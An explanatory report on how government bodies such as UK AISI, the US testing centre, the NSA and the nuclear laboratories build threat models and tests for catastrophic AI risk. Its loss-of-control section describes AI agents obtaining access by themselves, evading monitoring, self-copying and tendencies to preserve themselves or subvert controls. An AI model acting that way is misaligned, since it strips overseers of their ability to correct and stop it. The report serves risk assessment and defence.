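# How national security institutions turn catastrophic AI risk into research programmes

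## The institutions and the risks they are asked to study

Since 2023 several governments have asked AI security institutes, nuclear weapons laboratories, signals intelligence agencies and defence research funders to find out whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. These bodies test AI models, mostly the large general-purpose "frontier" models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build, and fund research on how such models fail and how people might abuse them. Some were founded for this work, but many are much older than the subject and apply methods from their earlier work, so a weapons laboratory starts from what it takes to build a weapon and a cyber agency from how an intruder gets in.

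### The terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a harm too large for ordinary means of recovery to handle, such as a fire that destroys a whole town, including its fire station. Governments have not agreed on how many deaths or how much financial damage makes a harm catastrophic. The cases officials raise most often are a biological or chemical weapon made with an AI model's help, a cyber attack on essential services, and an AI system that people cannot control.

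Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or a state to do harm. The system itself can be working properly, like the car a getaway driver uses.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend. Employers face a similar problem when they reward the wrong thing. For example, call centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they close will hang up on difficult customers.

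An accident can happen even when no one intends harm and the system pursues its intended goal. For example, a satnav with an old map might send a lorry over a weak bridge, causing it to collapse even though the software worked as designed.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the cause. Misalignment is the cause that researchers discuss most, but an ordinary fault could have the same result, as could a saboteur who deliberately released a self-copying system. Real cases will often fit more than one of these categories. If a thief tricks a bank's AI agent into emptying an account, one office could correctly file the case under crime and another under unreliable software.

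What a model can do and what it tends to do need separate tests. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find the most a model can do by using prompts, tools, extra training and a large computing budget, a process called elicitation. In a propensity evaluation, they look at what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The difference matters because a person misusing a model supplies the intention, so a dangerous capability and a gap in the safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse) are enough for harm. A misaligned system would need both the capability and the tendency to misbehave. Misuse is therefore easier to test for, because a tester can request something dangerous and grade the answer, but can't use a direct request to show what the model would do unprompted.

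A security framing treats AI risk as a national security matter, in terms of threats, adversaries and assets to protect. Measures chosen this way can guard against adversaries without addressing faults in the AI systems themselves, just as locks and a camera protect a house against burglars but not against faulty wiring.

### Who does what

Testing institutes examine the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies give its staff access to unreleased models, and they test leading systems both before and after release. They also brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries and fund outside researchers. The institute studies misuse, such as help with cyber attacks, as well as alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee them if they do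 not).

The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, to sign voluntary agreements with developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It also assesses US adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to trigger or control a program.

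Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada founded similar institutes in 2024, and France joined several existing agencies into one in early 2025. The European Commission's AI Office differs from these institutes because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models.

Only someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon can judge whether a model's advice on designing one is correct, and US law restricts that knowledge to people with special clearances. Many of them work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Three of these, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The wider network also employs biologists and chemists and runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. The laboratories can therefore do the classified testing that CAISI's unclassified evaluations leave out.

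Cyber security has its own agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive US government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water. Both gained a larger role in AI testing in June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service finds in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order frames AI "as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and the NSA is to apply it, heise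 online reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. In Britain, the equivalent expertise is in GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre. GCHQ has close ties to the testing institute, UK AISI, whose interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer.

Defence research bodies, by contrast, mostly treat AI as something to protect. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to do risky, long-term research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the US intelligence agencies. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) employs its own scientists and works for the Ministry of Defence. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the British government announced in November 2024, brings Dstl and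 GCHQ together with universities. Much of the research these bodies fund concerns how an enemy could fool or corrupt an AI system that their own side relies on.

### From Bletchley to the TRAINS taskforce

The concern reached these institutions quickly. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, the British government set up a small taskforce on frontier AI and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", wording broad enough to cover misuse, misalignment and accidents. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the US government announced a similarly named institute that week.

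President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests, in which people or programs act as an opponent to find out what a system can be made to do. It also directed the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI. Its definition of a dangerous model gave three examples of serious risk. Two were forms of misuse, namely helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyber attacks. The third was loss of control, in which a model evades human control through deception.

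In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to their models before and after release. A National Security Memorandum that October divided the testing by expertise. It assigned classified tests of cyber capability to the NSA and classified tests of nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department. The institute was to deal with companies and do voluntary, unclassified testing.

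On 20 November 2024 the US institute brought this work together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to lend experts and equipment, help develop new evaluation methods, and join in risk assessments and red-team exercises. In May 2026 NIST added that the taskforce had continued under the new administration and had participants from more than ten agencies.

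The taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, "and more". Its stated aims were to keep American leadership in AI and to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation to undermine national security". The list of subjects omits evasion of human control, one of the three examples in Biden's order a year earlier. The omission may mean little, since "and more" could cover it and the October memorandum had asked the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously. Still, while both institutes had "safety" in their names, officials described the largest joint testing effort in the US government almost wholly in terms of misuse.

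### New names

The British institute was the first to change its name. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. It added that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

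The Trump administration changed US AI policy before it renamed the US AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science", and Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed under cover of national security. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, noted at the time that the department had also reset the centre's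 priorities to make it industry's main contact for testing.

The latest name comes from a White House order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers, though not in statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the official reason, which is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how the public talks about AI.

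CAISI became CAISSI within about two weeks. The new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a founding member of TRAINS, on 13 November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

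The new vocabulary can mislead a reader of federal documents. Researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect well beyond the best human minds. The order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that US law already gives "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes a program that recommends films. The wording may change, since the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Agencies have applied the order unevenly, and Giella found both terms on the same pages of the State Department's and Energy Department's websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying AI. So when NIST asks for public comment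 on a draft about "SI-driven uplift", it means how much better people do at a task with today's AI than with the tools they would otherwise have.

Under its mandate, which survived the last renaming almost word for word, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A risk becomes demonstrable when somebody has worked out how to demonstrate it, which raises the question of how an agency turns a general fear of catastrophe into a task, an experiment and a score. The mandate also mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only those of adversaries. It is unclear whether this is an accident of drafting or a sign that treating AI as a security matter affects which fears get tested at all.

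## How a general fear is turned into a threat model

A threat model is a description of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. Before buying a lock, a shopkeeper makes a rough one by asking which door a burglar would try and with what tools. Analysts who start from a fear of what AI might do have to settle eight things before a test result can inform a decision. The table shows these for an invented case in which officials worry that AI will help criminals attack hospitals.

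| What analysts settle | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Criminals lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom |
| Actor or source | Gangs with some skill and no state behind them |
| Chain of steps | Steal a password, take over the network, lock the files before staff can react |
| Step that limits success | Taking over the network, which usually fails |
| AI capability that would ease it | Finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar network |
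| Test task | The model attacks a mock hospital network in a laboratory |
| Threshold | The score at which gangs would take over a network one time in ten |
| Decision | Whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards |

Agencies don't always fill in the rows in this order, but they need to fill in every one. If testers pick a task because it is easy to run and leave the earlier rows blank, nobody can connect the resulting score to a harm.

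### A worked example

The numbers here are invented too. Suppose that gangs make 200 attempts on hospitals a year. They steal a password in half of them. Once they have a password, they take over the network 5% of the time, and once they have the network, they lock the files in time on 40% of occasions. Multiplying gives the number of successful attacks:

200 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 a year

If a new AI model is good at finding weaknesses in networks and raises the chance of a takeover from 0.05 to 0.15, there would be 6 successful attacks a year. If the model instead wrote better scam emails and raised the chance of stealing a password from 0.5 to 0.6, there would be only 2.4.

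The takeover matters more because gangs have more room to improve at it. They already steal a password half the time, so even perfect emails could only double the number of successes, to 4. Perfect network skills would multiply it by twenty, to 40. Analysts therefore look for the bottleneck, the step that fails most often, and test for abilities that would make that step easier. They also have to consider the number of attempts, because an AI model that improved no step but let gangs make 600 attempts would also lead to 6 successes.

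The same calculation gives a threshold once the government has decided how many successful attacks a year it can tolerate, which is a political choice. If it decides on 4, the chance of a takeover can be no higher than 0.1, since 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4. Testers then have to work out which test score corresponds to 0.1.

Multiplying the average chances can also go badly wrong if the steps depend on each other. Suppose that skilled gangs make half of the 200 attempts, with chances of 0.8, 0.09 and 0.7 at the three steps, and amateurs make the other half, with chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4, so an analyst who multiplied them would expect only 2 successes. But the expected number is about 5, nearly all by the skilled gangs, because those who get through one step are mostly those who are good at the next. To avoid this error, the analyst has to ask how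 often each step succeeds for those who have already completed the earlier ones.

### Cyber attacks and crime in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which appears to date from 2025, describes a similar process for cyber attacks. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to choose scenarios that could cause significant harm. It defines the skills a model would need in each scenario and tries to establish how much expertise a person would need to elicit them. It then builds tests of increasing difficulty, up to tasks that need roughly professional skill. The institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests when it wrote the agenda. The agenda lists the search for bottlenecks as future work, which suggests that the institute built many of the tests before it knew which missing skills were holding attackers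 back.

On crime, the institute works with the Home Office, the police and other law enforcement bodies, and the national security agencies. Together they map how criminals might plausibly use a model and look for places where it would help them more than the internet or the dark web already does. The institute plans to break these accounts down into "load bearing activities", the steps that the rest of a crime depends on.

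The crime tests described in the agenda measure only whether a model complies with a request. Staff put a large set of questions about committing crimes to various models, and another model sorted the answers into refusals, insubstantial help and substantial help. The results don't show whether an answer would make a criminal more capable, since even a long answer about embezzlement might contain nothing a dishonest bookkeeper didn't already know. The institute acknowledges this limit, and also that the tests cover only single questions in text. It plans studies that compare people using a model with people using internet search.

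Outsiders cannot check most of this for gaps. The agenda omits the institute's work on chemistry and biology, on the grounds that its full methods and aims are too sensitive to publish. The secrecy has an obvious justification, but a missing scenario is the hardest fault to find even in a public threat model, because no one tests AI models for a scenario that was never written down.

### The American draft guidance

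The US institute set out its version for AI developers in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a second draft of voluntary guidance published in January 2025. In December 2026, NIST's news for the centre still listed that draft and no final version.

NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how far the model could help with each task, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign state would both like to automate the search for software flaws, but they would use the results differently. Developers then estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. In the hospital example, the marginal risk is the 4 extra attacks, not all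 6.

For chemical and biological weapons, NIST's guidance sorts the obstacles facing an attacker into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical obstacles include the practical know-how that laboratory work demands, and operational ones include finding premises, equipment and suppliers who don't ask questions. NIST includes motivation because help from a model could make a daunting project look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices. A model that removes the technical obstacles may still add little danger if the operational ones remain, for example if the attacker has no laboratory.

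No organisation knows enough to write a threat profile alone. Developers know what their models can do, while government agencies know more about who might attack, what they have tried before and what stopped them. NIST therefore suggests that agencies give companies suitable profiles to test against.

Testers often can't run the real task because it would be dangerous or illegal. NIST suggests substitutes, such as a harmless task that takes the same skills, a single step from the longer chain, or a task that experts are confident is easier than the real one. These substitutes are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. If a model fails at something easier than building a weapon, it almost certainly can't help much with the weapon, but success at the easier task doesn't show that it can. NIST therefore recommends starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding,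 realistic ones only if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. It also tells evaluators to allow for attackers who can spend more time and money on the model than the evaluators can.

The last two rows of the table are the least specific part of the guidance. NIST advises developers to decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability would require, and to base the release on evidence that those safeguards work. In serious cases they may have to delay the model. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The government later tried to set a threshold of its own for cyber capability.

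The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. Its definition of a powerful model, taken from Biden's 2023 order, includes loss of control. But a threat profile has to name somebody who uses the model to cause harm, so it cannot cover a model that causes harm on its own.

### Where the probabilities come from

Neither the British agenda nor the American draft contains a calculation like the one for the hospitals. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, has published some. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial that tried to turn a test score into the probability of one step in an attack on a large company, creating and installing malicious software. Cyber security experts looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty.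 For each puzzle, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at this step with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

The experts started from a 25% chance for a group without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. This gives a way to turn a test score into a probability, which the hospital example lacked. The percentages are estimates, though anyone who saw only them could easily mistake them for measurements. Even the 25% was an estimate by professional forecasters. The experts had about fifteen minutes for each puzzle, only seven of them answered every question, and their opinions differed widely. Murray and colleagues also discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

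A much larger exercise followed in December. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyber attack scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending scam emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They defined the steps of each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 kinds. Where a step can be done in several ways, they distinguished three cases: the attacker needs every method to work, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work, or the attacker has to pick just one.

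Nine experts estimated how AI changes one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Estimated risk rose with the AI of the time in seven scenarios and fell in two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the figures they started from, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall comes from a flaw in the estimation method rather than from AI.

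The figures for a world without AI are also weak. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims who fear for their reputations don't report successful attacks. The scenarios mostly leave out how defenders would respond. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This seems right. Two people arguing about whether AI makes cyber attacks "much more likely" may never find out why they disagree, but if one puts a step at 10% and the other puts the same step at 60%, they can start by comparing their reasons.

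None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. AI helped some attackers mainly by making attempts more successful, and others mainly by increasing the number of attackers or the damage, so finding the bottleneck in one scenario does little to identify it in another.

### Deriving biosecurity questions from a threat model

Many early tests of biological knowledge were large collections of questions that were not based on any particular attack. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that a low score on such a test can be falsely reassuring. A model might answer only a quarter of the questions correctly, but that quarter could include everything needed for one dangerous task.

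A team from two private firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, started with the attack and worked towards the questions. It recruited ten biosecurity experts who had worked or still worked at places such as the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate and the National Intelligence Council. With their help, it divided a bacterial attack into 9 categories, from deciding to attempt one to avoiding discovery, and then into 27 elements and 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or only useful, and judged how much a language model might help with it.

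Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team included the non-experts because most would-be attackers are not experts. It cut the list to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that anyone could answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general. In the next stage, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate test prompts. They kept 1,010, partly based on how well each prompt could reveal whether a model gives help that ordinary sources would not.

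The third stage was a trial on one model, which the team did not name. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 15 experts rate 942 of the model's answers. The experts scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty, the danger of making it public, and how likely a user would be to accept it and stop looking. Since every prompt belongs to a task, the ratings can show which part of an attack the model helps with most, and so where a safeguard would do the most good. The ratings are still opinions about text, as nobody in the trial tried to use the answers.

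The team acknowledges that the threat model behind the questions has limits. As far as the team knows, nobody who designs such tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers have to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of a route that they did not. The team also stopped using the phrase "biothreat chain" because its experts kept finding loops and alternative routes, which a simple multiplication does not account for. In the hospital example, a gang that fails to steal a password gives up, but a real gang might bribe a cleaner instead.

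*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a different framework, credits this work with moving beyond tests of information alone. It objects that the method still centres on separate tasks and has no explicit scale for how misuse escalates.

Test questions also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests no longer provide useful information, though the harder ones still distinguish between models. Ackerman's experts had tried to choose tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years. An agency could therefore need to keep replacing the questions it derives from its account of an attack, even if that account is sound.

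### When the AI system is the source of the harm

Every threat model so far involves a person who wants to do harm, but with misalignment the source of harm is the AI system itself. UK AISI's autonomous systems team borrowed two methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and added a third for designing tests.

The first borrowed method is fault tree analysis. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen to cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. For example, a kitchen fire spreads unnoticed if a fire starts AND the smoke alarm fails. The alarm fails if its battery is flat OR its sensor is broken. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate subtracts the probability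 that none of them occurs from 1. With a 10% chance of a flat battery and a 2% chance of a broken sensor, the alarm fails with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or about 12%.

A simple tree for misalignment might look like this:

```
An AI agent causes serious harm and nobody stops it in time
└─ AND
   ├─ Ability: it has the skills to cause the harm
   ├─ Opportunity (OR)
   │    ├─ its operators gave it the access it needed
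   │    └─ it obtained that access by itself
   ├─ Tendency: it acts this way without being asked
   └─ Failed detection (OR)
        ├─ monitoring missed what it was doing
        └─ an alert came too late
```

The tree is useful even without numbers, because preventing any one of the four branches prevents the accident. Limiting access reduces opportunity, and better monitoring improves detection. In a tree for misuse, the tendency would come from a criminal.

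The risk from misaligned systems is harder to quantify. The hospital calculation began with 200 attempts a year, which police or insurers could in principle count, but there is no such count for misaligned systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the method used for cyber attacks doesn't work for loss of control: researchers have no agreed way to divide it into steps, the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to make up for the missing data.

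A risk can exist even if no accident has been recorded. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, so a thousand uneventful trials are compatible with a rate of 0.3%. But the rule assumes independent trials under similar conditions. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, and all of them might behave well until the same unusual situation arises. It is also unclear whether to count a reply, a day's work or a whole model as one trial, and the developer may replace the model before anyone has collected much of a record.

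The branches are not independent either. A more capable system may also be better at avoiding detection, and if so, multiplying the two probabilities as if they were unrelated would make the accident look rarer than it is. Another reason Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside is that the method involves looking for parts that fail and a clear triggering event, but people might lose control of a system gradually, without anything breaking.

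The second method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is meant for accidents of that kind. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents.

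A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose a supervisor can halt an AI agent that is repairing a company's software. The supervisor might fail to halt it when necessary, or might halt it when stopping is harmful, for example when a live system is only half repaired. The halt might also come too late or end too soon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome, because AI systems and their human controllers can work at very different speeds. It adds that a loss can occur even when every component is working properly.

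Carlucci and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary but typical AI company, pieced together from public documents, that uses a coding agent on its own systems. One hazard they identified was safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities. Using a related method for analysing written plans, they questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast an agent acts. They also found that the published policies named someone with authority to widen a model's use but nobody with authority to narrow it. Real companies may have such a person without saying so publicly, but testing the model alone would not have led anyone to ask.

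A drawback of STPA is that its results depend on who does the work. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could read the same documents and come up with different diagrams and hazards. The method also produces a list of requirements, such as faster monitoring, but no probability from which an agency could calculate a threshold.

The AI Security Institute uses a third method to design its tests, a graph of sub-capabilities. The team starts with an ability that could defeat human control, such as copying itself to other computers, and breaks it down into the skills it requires. It links these skills in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of one-way arrows that never form a loop. One skill can support several others. The team then builds a test for each skill, often with mock websites and networks, so that it can see models improve at individual skills before any model has the full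 ability.

This fills in the fifth and sixth rows of the table, the capability and the test task, without estimates of how often anything happens. However, the graph covers only the routes its designers thought of, and a model that passes every small test may still be unable to combine the skills. The graph also covers only the ability branch of the fault tree. Once the team knows what current controls can handle, it can use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, to judge which new abilities would defeat those controls. The agenda has no equivalent for tendency, and leaves tests of how inclined models are to preserve themselves or subvert controls to future research.

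## Expert red-teaming and classified tests

Once an agency has used a threat model to identify which abilities would help an attacker, it has to find out whether a given AI model has them. In automated tests, every model gets the same questions and its answers are scored. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and choose each question based on the model's last answer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes expert red-teaming as one of three main ways to test for misuse, alongside automated tests and trials that compare people working with and without a model.

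Red-teaming needs specialists mainly because someone has to judge whether the model's answers are correct. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a person without the relevant expertise can't judge an answer by how well it reads.

Some companies hire these specialists privately. Amazon used the consultancy Deloitte to test its Nova models on biology. It used Nemesys Insights, one of the two firms behind the biosecurity questions described earlier, to test them on nuclear and radiological threats. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Nemesys started with human red-teaming about how non-state groups might get or use illicit material, then moved on to set prompts and trials with people. The order makes sense because a list of questions can cover only what its writers thought of, and open-ended probing gives them more ideas for questions.

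Specialists can also give opinions that no test score captures. Those who red-teamed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, tended to see it as a tool that speeds up research but doesn't produce truly new insights. But such opinions depend on who the experts are, how much time they have and which tasks they try.

In tests on nuclear weapons, a precise question about weapon design can itself be classified, because anyone who reads it learns which detail matters. The specialists therefore need a copy of the model on a classified computer system, and their assessments of its answers are classified too. They must then explain to the developer what to fix, even though the developer's staff may not be cleared to read the answers that caused concern.

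### From nuclear red-teaming to a classifier

In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could use Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to help develop a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Anthropic revealed the project that November and believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

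The two sides did announce a tool that came out of the work. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter does. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing.

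The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so to measure that accuracy, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated additional artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

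The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts were of each kind, but the three figures give a rough answer. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were worrying, the overall error rate is 5.2% of *p*:

0.052 × *p* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

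With 300 prompts, that means about 220 worrying ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

Finding no false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, by the rule of thumb from the previous section. Worrying conversations are rare among real users, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear matters and 10 of them are worrying (invented numbers). The classifier would catch nine or ten. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be right.

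False alarms appeared once Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second program, which summarises many flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running and so couldn't have written their prompts to suit it. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic. The rate of missed conversations would be especially hard to measure, because someone would have to search the conversations the classifier hadn't flagged.

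The test prompts also came from the same agency as the list of warning signs, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept some prompts back for a final test after the last adjustment. If it didn't, the published score may overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. The score is decent evidence that the classifier recognises the conversations that worried the NNSA, but not evidence of how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, which the red-teaming was meant to find out.

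### The weapons laboratories as testers and customers

By July 2024, Los Alamos had set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG) to study the benefits of AI, reduce its risks and promote its secure use. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the group alongside a study with OpenAI on whether a model helps people with biology laboratory work. Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at the laboratory, called the study an example of what AIRTAG wanted to foster.

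Generous later moved to the laboratory's National Security AI Office and turned to strategy. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the current US defence programme predates capable machine intelligence and cannot preserve national security by itself. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* highlights the paper's comparison with the early nuclear age, when atomic weapons forced the country to build new security institutions. Like the classifier's score, the paper does not show what the laboratory's specialists have found when they test a model.

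Much of what the laboratories have made public since 2025 concerns their own use of AI. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and now runs OpenAI's reasoning models on it (NNSA, 2025). *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes work at Sandia on AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions in nuclear command and control. Livermore uses advanced computing to track the spread of weapons. CSIS warns that these partnerships create new targets for spies, and that officials could mistake an attempt to steal a company's trade secrets for an attempt to steal nuclear secrets.

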